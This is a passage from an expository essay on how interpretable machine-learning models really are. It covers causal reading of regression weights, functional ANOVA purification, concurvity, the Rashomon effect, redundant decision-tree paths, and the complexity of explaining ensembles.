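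Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. They assume that age affects smoking, and that both affect the risk of HIV and of stroke. To compare people with and without HIV fairly, the researchers use a logistic regression with HIV, smoking and age. If the assumptions are right, the weights mean the following:

- The weight for HIV is its total effect on the log-odds of stroke, for people of a given age and smoking level.
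- The weight for smoking leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely, because the model compares people with the same HIV status.
- The weight for age leaves out the effects of age that work through smoking or HIV.

The difference can reverse a conclusion. Take the table of flu cases again, but let the 1,000 people be patients in a trial that gives a drug to a random half of them. The drug raises blood pressure, so 80% of those who take it develop high blood pressure, compared with 20% of the others. Their risk of a heart attack is:

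risk = 0.10 + 0.20 × high blood pressure − 0.05 × drug

Of the patients who take the drug, 21% have a heart attack, compared with 14% of the others. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know about this increase of 7 percentage points, but the weight of −0.05 makes the drug look protective. For the flu vaccine, −0.05 was the right answer and +0.07 was misleading.

The numbers in the two examples are identical, so we cannot calculate from the data which weight to use. We have to know that the drug raises blood pressure and that vaccination does not affect age.

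Missing features can also affect some weights and not others. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke, such as stress. The weight for HIV is still correct, because in their example stress is related to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. But the weight for smoking is now wrong, because it includes some of the effect of stress.

The weight for age is wrong too, although stress and age are unrelated in the population. If older people and stressed people are both more likely to smoke, a young smoker is more likely to be stressed than an old smoker. Comparing smokers of different ages therefore also compares people with different levels of stress. The researchers cannot avoid this by leaving smoking out of the model, because they need it to get the weight for HIV right.

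If there is no such unmeasured cause, they can estimate all three total effects by training three models:

| Total effect on stroke | Features in the model |
| --- | --- |
| HIV | HIV, smoking, age |
| Smoking | Smoking, age |
| Age | Age |

Westreich and Greenland suggest that papers report only the weight for the main cause under study, or state clearly what kind of effect each weight represents. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, advises against reporting the other weights at all. That is sensible for a study with one causal question, but it would leave a reader of a decomposable model with only one part to interpret. Papers still commonly present all the weights together, according to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates the problem with data on almost three million births in California.

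The same caution applies to the curves of an additive model. The age curve in the pneumonia model shows how predicted risk differs by age among patients who match on every other feature, including blood urea nitrogen. If old age raises the risk of death partly by damaging the kidneys, some of its effect appears on the graph for blood urea nitrogen instead. The age curve is correct as a term in the sum, but it may understate how much more dangerous pneumonia is for old people.

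### Studying the model as a whole

Scientists have long built models whose parts stand for parts of the world. In Newton's law of gravity, one symbol stands for the mass of a planet and another for its distance from the sun. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model elementwise representational if all its variables, relations and parameters represent something in the world. Building such a model usually requires background knowledge about which features matter and what form their relations take. If a model is not elementwise representational, one cannot simply translate its weights into facts about the world.

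Their example is a fictional researcher, Laura, who uses real data on students in Portugal to study how language skills relate to mathematical skills. Grades run from 0 to 20, and the average grade in Portuguese is 12.55. She starts with a linear model:

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Both numbers correspond to something about students. The 95% confidence interval for the weight of 0.77 runs from 0.63 to 0.91, but it is valid only if the relationship is linear and the model's other assumptions hold.

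Laura then trains a neural network on all the available features, which reduces the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. Part of the improvement may come from the extra features rather than the network. The network's individual weights no longer correspond to anything about students, because a large weight could raise, lower or hardly affect the predicted grade, depending on the rest of the network.

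Freiesleben and colleagues suggest treating such a model as representing the world only as a whole. Laura starts by asking what maths grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese, rather than what a weight means. A perfect model of this kind would predict the average maths grade for every combination of features. She can therefore answer her question by averaging the network's predictions over students with that grade in Portuguese, as in the M-plot for the honey jars.

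Because some grades are rare, she adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grades moved up or down by one to three points, to reflect the inconsistency of grading. The resulting curve rises clearly between grades 8 and 17. Few students fall outside that range, and the confidence intervals there are too wide for firm conclusions.

The same approach can recover both answers about the flu vaccine from the model that includes age:

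- **Real age groups:** 80% of vaccinated people are elderly, so their average predicted risk is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21%. For the others it is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. The difference is +7 percentage points.
- **The same ages for everyone:** Half the population is elderly. If everyone were vaccinated, the average predicted risk would be 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%. If nobody were, it would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. The difference is −5 percentage points.

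Neither calculation requires looking inside the model, so both would work equally well with an accurate neural network. But they require data on people's ages, and someone has to choose between them. The second gives the effect of the vaccine if age is the only thing that influences both vaccination and flu. The first gives the effect of the drug that raises blood pressure.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept this limit. Ordinary prediction models capture associations, so Laura cannot learn from her network alone whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths grade.

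## Can the same predictions be divided into different parts?

The weights and curves discussed so far each came from one version of a model. But training data contain only totals, and there is often more than one way to divide the same totals among the parts. What a reader learns from the parts then depends partly on how the software happened to divide the totals. This problem arises even in additive models, and in neural networks people also have to choose the units.

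### Moving constants between curves

In the mildest case, a constant moves from one part to another. Adding 0.3 to the pneumonia model's age curve at every age and subtracting 0.3 from its asthma term for every patient changes no prediction. But the age curve's height at 45 rises from −0.27 to +0.03, which suggests that a 45-year-old has a higher risk than average.

Zhang and colleagues give this as the most obvious way the parts of an additive model can vary. Caruana and colleagues remove this variation by centring each curve on zero, which doesn't change the difference between any two points on a curve.

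### Trading main effects for interactions

Centring the curves is not enough once a model has pair terms. Suppose an alarm goes off only if two switches are both on. With 0 for off and 1 for on, the rule is:

x1 AND x2 = x1x2

This looks like a pure interaction, because neither switch has a main effect, a term of its own. Someone who writes −1 for off and +1 for on has z = 2x − 1 for each switch. Then x = (1 + z)/2, and the rule becomes:

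x1 AND x2 = (1 + z1)(1 + z2)/4 = (1 + z1 + z2 + z1z2)/4

Now each switch has a main effect as large as the interaction, but the result is still 1 when both switches are on and 0 otherwise.

In the same coding, "x1 OR x2" is (3 + z1 + z2 − z1z2)/4. Its main effects are the same as those of AND, and its interaction has the same size but the opposite sign. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* to show that the same function can be written as several models with contradictory interpretations.

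The four plots of land are a more practical example. They yielded 10 with neither treatment, 14 with fertiliser alone, 12 with irrigation alone and 20 with both. Both of these descriptions are exact:

| Coding | Constant | Fertiliser | Irrigation | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for no, 1 for yes | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 for no, +1 for yes | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

According to the first row, the interaction matters as much as the fertiliser. According to the second, it matters a third as much.

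Even the direction of a main effect can change, as the weight on dose did when the analyst measured age from 50. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on additive neural networks, gives this example:

x1 + x2 + x1x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1(x2 + 2)

The main effect of x1 rises in the version on the left and falls in the version on the right. A formula from Lengerich and colleagues gives a third version, (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which has no main effects.

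### Functional ANOVA and purification

To choose among such versions, one needs a rule. The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes a function as a constant, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair, and so on:

F(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + ...

The rule is that a term may contain only what simpler terms cannot express. Formally, each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features, and every term except f0 must average zero. In a table for two features, each row and each column must average zero when cells are weighted by how often each combination occurs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who developed it for independent features in 1948. Later authors extended it to dependent features.

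Lengerich and colleagues turn a finished model into this form by a procedure they call purification. It moves averages out of the pair terms and into the main effects. Suppose the model of the four plots starts in 0/1 coding, so the pair table contains a 4 for plots with both treatments and zeros elsewhere. If all four combinations are equally common, the steps are:

1. For fertilised plots, the pair table contains 0 and 4, which average 2. Subtract 2 from both entries and add it to the fertiliser term, which rises from 4 to 6.
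2. For dry plots, the table now contains 0 and −2, which average −1. For irrigated plots it contains 0 and +2, which average +1. Move both averages into the irrigation term, whose values become −1 for dry land and 3 for irrigated land.
3. Centre the two main effects. Fertiliser becomes −3 or +3, irrigation becomes −2 or +2, and the constant becomes 14.

The pair table now contains +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the result is the second row of the table above. No predicted yield changes at any step. When some combinations are more common than others, moving the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again, so the program has to repeat the steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that about ten rounds are enough to reduce the remaining averages to a thousandth.

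Purification can change a heat map substantially. Lengerich and colleagues used XGBoost with two-feature trees to predict house prices in California. Before purification, the heat map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean because it contained main effects from the areas around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Moving these effects to the single-feature curves corrected the error.

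The additive models of Lou and colleagues need less correction because training fits the single-feature curves before the pair terms. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a feature that appears in many pair terms. Fitting the curves first therefore does not fully remove the need for correction.

Researchers who study interactions can also draw wrong conclusions if they skip purification. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a test of whether random forests can find interactions between genes. The test included artificial data with an "interaction only" pattern and a "synergistic" pattern. After purification, both had an interaction of 0.25, but the main effects were 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The patterns therefore differed in their main effects, although their names suggest a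 difference in interaction strength.

### The choice of population

The averages in purification depend on how common each case is. If 90% of both fertilised and unfertilised land is irrigated, the average effect of fertiliser is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. If only 10% is irrigated, the average effect is 4.4. Two regions using the same model could therefore get different main effects.

The same holds for x1 + x2 + x1x2. Raising x1 by one changes the result by 1 + x2, so if the features are independent, the purified main effect of x1 has a slope of 1 plus the average of x2. The slope is 1 if x2 averages 0 and −1 if it averages −2. If both features average −1, neither has a main effect. Each of the three versions above is therefore the purified version for some population.

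Lengerich and colleagues compared several weightings, including equal weight for every combination and the frequencies in the training data. When they trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, the choice of weighting considerably changed the strength of the main effects. They think the weighting should match the true distribution of the inputs, but people seldom know it.

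Among recent methods, *SCAN* averages over the features as if they were independent, while the method of Ferrere and colleagues uses the combinations that actually occur together. Neither choice is wrong, but anyone who reports a main effect should say which population it refers to. The choice of population matters most when people compare groups, and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns about that use.

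Even after an analyst chooses a population, there may be more than one way to divide the predictions. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) prove that the decomposition is unique if every combination of categories can occur, but they cannot guarantee this otherwise. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so most real datasets lack most of them. When combinations are missing, Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest decomposition, which relies as far as possible on the effects of single features and pairs. This is a reasonable choice, but the analyst makes it without the data requiring it.

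### Features that overlap

Suppose a greenhouse has two thermometers that always agree, and plants grow by 3 units per degree. A linear model could give the thermometers weights of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 103 and −100. All three fit the data perfectly, because the data determine only the sum of the weights. A penalty on large weights would select 1.5 and 1.5, but that choice would come from the penalty rather than the data.

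The versions of AND were one function written in several ways, but the greenhouse models are different functions. Their predictions match only while the thermometers give the same reading. If the second thermometer starts to read one degree too high, the first model's prediction stays the same, the second's rises by 1.5 and the third's falls by 100.

Additive models have a broader form of this problem, concurvity. It occurs when some function of one feature can stand in for a sum of functions of the others:

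hi(xi) ≈ Σ hj(xj), summing over the other features

One can then add any multiple of hi to the curve for feature i and, for every other feature j, subtract the same multiple of hj from its curve, and the predictions hardly change.

Concurvity can occur even when the features are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x1 follows a bell curve around zero and x2 is its absolute value, |x1|. Their correlation is zero because x2 is the same whether x1 is −2 or +2. If the target equals x2, a model can make the same predictions with a straight line for x2, a V-shaped curve for x1, or half of each.

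Zhang and colleagues tested a harder case from earlier work, with seven features and this target:

y = 2x1² + x5³ + 2 sin(x6) + noise

The data also follow x5 = x3² plus a little noise, so x3⁶ is a good substitute for x5³. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on different sets of features:

| Features | Typical test error | Standard deviation over five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
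| x1, x5, x6 | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| x1, x3, x6 | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The noise in y has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model could do much better than these. The last two rows differ by about as much as results vary between runs. Yet one model has a curve for x5 and none for x3, while the other does the reverse. Someone who saw only the second model might conclude that x5 is irrelevant, although it is the feature that appears in the formula for y.

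### A penalty on concurvity

Siems and colleagues try to prevent such ambiguity during training. They add a penalty to the usual error:

penalty = λ × average of |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))| over all pairs of features

λ sets the strength of the penalty. If no two curves have correlated outputs, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, which is zero only if every curve is flat. Curves that vary therefore cannot cancel each other out the way the weights of 103 and −100 do.

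In a test with two identical features, networks without the penalty used both, while those with it used one or the other. Siems and colleagues also trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it on California house prices. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty and were nearly flat with it. The penalty raised the typical error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

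With the penalty, the importance of each feature also varied less between runs. But for overlapping pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importance scores fell into two clusters, as would be expected if some networks relied more on one feature and some on the other. The penalty makes a single model easier to read, but the random numbers at the start of training can still affect which of two overlapping features the model uses.

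Zhang and colleagues offer a counterexample, in which the two features have a correlation of 0.9:

f = min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2

Raising the smaller feature by one adds 0.9, while raising the larger one by one subtracts 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues trained additive models on data from this function, a stronger penalty made the two curves less correlated, but their outputs remained non-linearly dependent. Correlation measures only linear dependence, which is why it also did not detect the link between x1 and |x1|. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing any form of dependence instead.

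They also describe the individual effects as sloping downward, because the two individual terms have coefficients of −0.1. This part of the argument is weaker, because under the functional ANOVA, min(x1, x2) contains main effects of its own, with an average slope of 0.5 for each feature. The purified main effects therefore slope upward, by 0.4 on average.

### Equally accurate algorithms, different curves

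The choice of training algorithm can have similar effects on real data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares nine algorithms for training additive models without pair terms. The ten datasets range from 457 heart patients to 284,807 credit card transactions and include the pneumonia data. The best four algorithms had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other.

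One dataset covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six features. The task is to predict who will reoffend:

| Algorithm | AUC, ten datasets | AUC, defendants | Effect of race in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, features in turn | 0.866 | 0.743 | Clear |
| Boosted trees, best feature first | 0.862 | 0.745 | Little or none |
| Smooth curves | 0.865 | 0.743 | Strong |

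On this dataset the AUC varies by about 0.015 between runs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer any of the three. The algorithms also give different effects for the length of a defendant's stay. In the smooth model, risk rises steeply with length of stay, while a fourth algorithm, which penalises every step in a curve, shows no effect (its AUC is 0.742).

The first two algorithms differ mainly in the order in which they make small corrections. One goes through every feature in turn, so race gets a share of whatever it can explain. The other always picks the feature that reduces the error most, so stronger features that overlap with race can be credited with its effect first. Chang and colleagues therefore warn that a model with a flat curve for race can still have learned a bias through other features.

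Models that use few features can also be less accurate for small groups. On census data about income, the "best feature first" version had a 5% higher error overall than the version that takes features in turn, but a 19% higher error for the 271 people in the category "other race". Among the defendants, the error was 6% higher for the 31 Asians and 2% lower for the 11 Native Americans, but groups this small provide only weak evidence.

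It is also hard to tell which curves match reality. In intensive-care data, the tree-based models show dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when they kept the patients' features and generated new outcomes from a smooth model, the tree-based methods still learned a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. At least some of the pattern may therefore come from the algorithm.

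The same test included outcomes from five kinds of model, and each algorithm tended to do best when the true curves came from its own kind. Chang and colleagues scored each algorithm by its worst result across the five kinds, on a scale where the best algorithm in a comparison gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The highest average score was 54. They recommend tree-based methods overall, partly because smooth curves miss real sudden changes. This is sensible advice for choosing a method, but it does not show that any particular bump in a tree-based curve is real.

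### The Rashomon effect

Many models can predict about equally well while using the data in very different ways. In 2001, Leo Breiman, who helped develop the heart-attack tree, named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate it with data on loan applicants from the credit-scoring company FICO. They scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error rose:

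| Model | Accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Use of revolving credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The use of revolving credit is the most important of the three features in the logistic regression but has no importance in the additive model. A bank that examined only one of these models would be misled about what predicts default.

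Noise is one cause of the effect. If chance strongly influences who repays, even the best model makes many mistakes, and many slightly different models fit the data about as well. Breiman suggested combining good models into an ensemble. According to *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), this may only move the problem from single models to ensembles, since many different ensembles may also fit well.

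Rudin and colleagues propose studying all the good models together. This Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is close to the lowest possible, for example within 1%. Researchers can then find the smallest and largest importance each feature has in any model in the set. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* applies this to diabetes data and finds that glucose stays important even in the good model that relies on it least, which is much stronger evidence that glucose matters than high importance in one model.

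The paper also examines a model of deaths in intensive care, in which the curve for one feature dips suddenly at a value of about 330. The feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Of 10,000 models sampled from the approximate Rashomon set, 7,012 had a downward jump at that point, but some of the others had an upward one. Only about one patient in 8,000 falls in that step of the curve, so its height hardly affects accuracy.

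Chang and colleagues found a drop at 332 in the same feature but explained it differently. Doctors usually don't measure this feature in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a filled-in value should be common and the step is rare. The step may lie right beside the common value.

Ranges of importance can mislead when features overlap. In the greenhouse, each thermometer has a minimum importance of zero, because a good model can always use the other one. Every good model needs at least one of them, but an analyst who looked at each minimum separately could conclude that temperature is dispensable.

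Finding the whole set of good models takes much more computation than finding one, but the methods are improving. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a 2025 algorithm lists small decision trees from best to worst, so users can stop once they have enough. A faster method from the same year finds nearly all the good trees. For additive models, researchers calculate the extremes of the set without listing its members.

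Other recent work concerns how to present the results. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the effect curves of near-optimal models and adds confidence intervals. The intervals are essential because a rising curve and a falling one can average to a flat line that describes neither model. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) includes a dashboard that shows the three most important features in each good model.

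In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) used people's preferences to choose between versions of a model. They trained 92 versions of an additive model of bicycle rentals, each explaining at least 83% of the variance. A program used ratings from 53 people to choose a version for each of them, selecting 44 different versions in all. The insights these people wrote down were no better than those of 55 people who received a version at random. Preference is a doubtful guide in any case, because the version someone finds most helpful may not be the one that best describes bicycle rentals.

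### Does a deployed model need unique parts?

Someone who runs or audits one deployed model may not care that other models would have predicted equally well. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this. They think one stable solution may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need predictable behaviour, but that relying on one is risky when the goal is insight into the data.

The examples support this distinction. If an auditor adds up all the terms that involve fertiliser, she will find from either description of the four plots that fertiliser raises the predicted yield by 4 on dry land and 8 on irrigated land. If the deployed greenhouse model has weights of 103 and −100, she needs to see those weights, because they show that a small fault in one thermometer would ruin the predictions. Weights of 1.5 and 1.5 would be easier to explain, but they would belong to a different model.

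However, audits often examine more than what the model computes. Suppose a court uses the model of reoffending whose curve for race is nearly flat. The curve correctly shows that changing a defendant's recorded race would hardly affect the score, but the scores may still be associated with race through other features.

A developer with several equally accurate models could also choose the one with the most reassuring graphs, and no one could tell this from the graphs alone. An auditor could check by measuring the effect of race in other models that predict equally well.

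## Do readable parts give short explanations of a prediction?

The usual explanation of a decision tree's prediction is the path that leads to it. Every test on the path is easy to read, but some may be unnecessary for the explanation. For example, a tree can compute "x or y", where each feature is 0 or 1, by testing y first and predicting 1 if y is 1. Otherwise it tests x and predicts 1 only if x is 1. When y is 0 and x is 1, the path is "y = 0 AND x = 1". But x = 1 is enough, because the tree would also predict 1 if y were 1.

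*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) discusses a textbook decision tree that sorts points into crosses and circles with the tests "y > 0.73" and "x > 0.64". The tree classifies a point with y = 0.5 and x = 0.9 as a cross. The path to this result includes the test on y, so the low value of y appears to matter, but when x = 0.9 the tree gives a cross for any value of y.

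### Sufficient reasons and redundant tests

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. It is irreducible if removing any one of its values would allow the prediction to change. A test on a path is redundant if the other tests on the path fix the prediction without it.

Breiman's heart-attack tree contains two redundant tests. It predicts death for every patient whose lowest blood pressure was not above 91, so it has four paths:

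| Path | Prediction | Redundant test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure not above 91 | Death | None |
| Pressure above 91, age not over 62.5 | Survival | None |
| Pressure above 91, age over 62.5, no tachycardia | Survival | Age over 62.5 |
| Pressure above 91, age over 62.5, tachycardia | Death | Pressure above 91 |

In the last path, a pressure above 91 doesn't count towards the prediction of death, because with a lower pressure the tree would have predicted death straight away. A doctor who reads only the path might think it does, because the path doesn't show the branch that the patient did not take.

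A sufficient reason can also involve features that the path never tests. A 70-year-old with tachycardia and a blood pressure of 85 follows the first path, which tests only blood pressure. Low blood pressure is a sufficient reason for predicting death, but so are age and tachycardia together.

Features that guarantee the predicted class do not necessarily determine its probability. Another of Izza and colleagues' trees predicts whether someone will play tennis. It tests humidity first, then whether the day is overcast. On a humid, overcast day it predicts tennis, and "overcast" is a sufficient reason because the tree also predicts tennis whenever humidity is normal. But the two leaves that predict tennis assign it different probabilities (83.3% in one of them), so humidity still affects the probability.

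### How to remove redundant tests

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reduces a path in a decision tree from five tests to two. The tree, built by a program that looks for accurate trees with few leaves, predicts whether x has won a game of tic-tac-toe. Each test checks whether a certain square contains an x. The path predicts a win if there is an x in the bottom right and top right corners but not in the centre, the top left or the bottom left.

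To see which tests matter, one can look at the three paths that lead to the opposite prediction and note where each conflicts with the five-test path:

| Path to "x has not won" | Conflicting squares |
| --- | --- |
| No x in the centre, top left or bottom right | Bottom right |
| No x in the centre or top left, x in the bottom right, no x in the bottom left or top right | Top right |
| No x in the centre, x in the top left, no x in the bottom left or top right | Top left, top right |

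The prediction stays fixed as long as the reason includes at least one conflict with each of these paths. The bottom right corner is the only test that conflicts with the first path, and the top right corner is the only one that conflicts with the second. The top right corner also conflicts with the third path, so the other three tests are redundant.

The short version also makes it easier to see what is wrong with the tree. Two xs in the right-hand corners are enough for it to predict a win, whatever is on the rest of the board. The five-test path looks like a more careful assessment of the game. (The tree's accuracy is 83%.)

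For larger trees, a program can drop the tests on a path one at a time. After each one, it checks whether a leaf with a different prediction has become reachable, and puts the test back if so. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. In Izza and colleagues' experiments, removing the redundancy from a tree took 0.06 seconds on average with one training program and 0.29 seconds with another, while training the trees with the first program took 70 seconds on average.

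### How common is redundancy?

A path in a decision tree can be longer than the shortest explanation of its prediction by any factor. Suppose a building has 20 smoke detectors and the alarm should sound if any of them detects smoke. A tree has to test one detector first. If that detector has found smoke, the tree can stop. If not, it has to test the other 19 in the same way. One path therefore tests all 20 and finds smoke only at the last, although smoke at that detector is a sufficient reason for the alarm. Changing the order of the tests doesn't avoid this, and no smaller tree gives the right answer in every case. Izza and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of features.

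Some trees have no redundancy. A tree for the staircase light with two switches needs both tests on every path, because flipping either switch always changes the light. But Izza and colleagues show that only a very restricted class of functions allows trees without redundancy, and they expect such trees to be rare in practice.

They also trained trees on 67 public datasets. With Interpretable AI, a program designed to produce readable trees, an average of 32.1% of the paths contained a redundant test, even though the trees had at most six levels. With an older program, ITI, the average was 46.9%.

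The share of redundant paths was 86% in a tree that evaluates cars, but only one of 64 paths was redundant in a tree that recognises letters, and none of 61 in one that recognises handwritten digits. A test can be redundant only if different branches lead to the same prediction, which probably happens less often when there are 10 or 26 possible answers.

Making a tree as small as possible doesn't solve the problem. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from programs that search for the best sparse tree, and found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. These percentages are rough because each tree has only five to nine leaves, but the smoke detector example shows why small trees can be redundant too. The paper also lists 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, each with at least one redundant path.

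The largest reductions are in deep trees. In one trained on thyroid data, a path with 40 tests shrinks to five or six features. Some of this reduction probably comes from counting each feature once, even if the path tests it several times.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This seems too strong, since their own algorithms produce irreducible explanations in a fraction of a second. The path, including its redundant tests, is also a correct account of the calculation. But their results show that someone can understand every test on a path without knowing which ones matter.

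### The smallest sufficient reason

One prediction can have many irreducible reasons. In one of the larger trees, a single path with ten tests has 39 such reasons, each with two to four features. Dropping one test at a time doesn't always find the shortest reason, which would be the natural one to give people.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant either has a guarantor or has a job, savings and no past defaults. Its decision tree checks the job, savings and defaults first, and checks for a guarantor only if one of those three conditions fails. An applicant who meets all four conditions follows a path with three tests. None of the three is redundant, because an applicant without a guarantor would have to pass them all. But the guarantor alone is also sufficient for approval, so there is a shorter explanation than the one the path gives.

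The shortest reason for a prediction is the smallest set of features such that every path to a different prediction conflicts with at least one of them. It is easy to check which paths a single feature conflicts with, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly as features are added. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for a single tree.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would make every problem in NP solvable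 in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P is not equal to NP, but nobody has proved it.

In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proposed using this classification to compare models. They call one type of model more "computationally interpretable" than another with respect to a question if the question belongs to a strictly lower complexity class for the first type. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to study ensembles, in which many simple models vote on a prediction.

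### One model and many

Checking a proposed sufficient reason is easy for a single tree. The program follows every branch that the given values allow and checks whether they all end in the same prediction. Checking is also easy for a linear classifier, because the program can set each of the other features to the value least favorable to the prediction and test whether the total still reaches the threshold.

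An explanation that is easy to check can still be long. Suppose the spam filter with 5,000 words records only whether each word occurs, and 1,000 of these words lower the log-odds by 0.3 each. Suppose also that an email with none of those 1,000 words has a total of 2.0, where anything above zero counts as spam. Adding any seven of them would lower the total by 2.1 and change the prediction. A sufficient reason can therefore leave at most six of them unspecified and must state that at least 994 are absent. A list of the email's largest terms, like the ones Caruana and colleagues made for their patients, would be much shorter, but it would not guarantee the prediction.

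Bassan and colleagues compare single models with ensembles:

| Question about one prediction | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do these values fix the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Could changing at most d features alter it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d values? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
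| For what share of the other features' values does it stay the same? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Here, a counterexample is an input that has the given values but gets a different prediction. The class #P contains counting problems. Researchers think that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would be hard even with a machine that instantly solved every problem in NP.

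Neither trees nor linear models are easier to explain in every row of the table. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for a tree but easy for a linear model, while calculating the share is easy for a tree but hard for a linear model. Every task in the table is hard for ensembles. Combining neural networks into an ensemble adds no such difficulty, because the ensemble is itself a neural network, and a single network is already hard to explain.

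Keeping each tree small does not make an ensemble easy to explain if it has enough trees. Suppose each of 1,000 trees votes yes only for one combination of three feature values, such as "a is on, b is off, c is on". If we add 999 trees that always vote yes, the ensemble predicts yes exactly when at least one of the first 1,000 does. Checking whether it always predicts yes then means checking whether those combinations cover every possible input, which is a standard coNP-complete problem and the basis of the proof by Bassan and colleagues. The difficulty comes entirely from how the trees combine, since each one is trivial to read.

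This gives some support to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' view that combining trees destroys transparency, since there may be no efficient way to check even whether three given values determine a random forest's prediction.

### A few trees or two linear models

The number of trees matters more than their size. Attaching a copy of a second tree to every leaf of the first gives a single tree that contains both votes. If each has 101 leaves, the combined tree has at most 10,201, which a computer can easily handle. Three trees give about a million leaves. For any fixed number of trees, the work is polynomial in their size, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. The forest of 500 trees with 100 tests each would need up to 101^500 leaves, a number with 1,003 digits.

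Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones when explanations matter. This advice is reasonable if "a few" means two or three. Ten trees of this size allow about 10^20 combinations of leaves, though ten still counts as a fixed number in the theory. Using fewer trees also does not make it easy to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree.

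Two linear models are enough to make the problem hard. The reason is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. From 14, 23, 31, 46 and 58, one can make 100 (23 + 31 + 46) but not 101. Two linear tests can detect an exact match, because a total passes both "at most 100" and "at least 100" only if it is 100.

Bassan and colleagues' proof reverses these tests. Each number belongs to a feature that can be on or off. One linear model votes yes if the numbers for the features that are on total less than 100, and the other votes yes if they total more than 100. A tie counts as yes. When every feature is off, the total is 0, so the models disagree and the ensemble predicts yes. The same happens at every other total except 100, where both models vote no.

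With a target of 100, the ensemble does not predict yes for every combination of features, but with a target of 101 it does. In general, it always predicts yes only if no selection of the numbers adds up to the target, so a fast way to check sufficient reasons would also solve the subset-sum problem. Five numbers allow only 32 selections, but 60 allow more than a billion billion.

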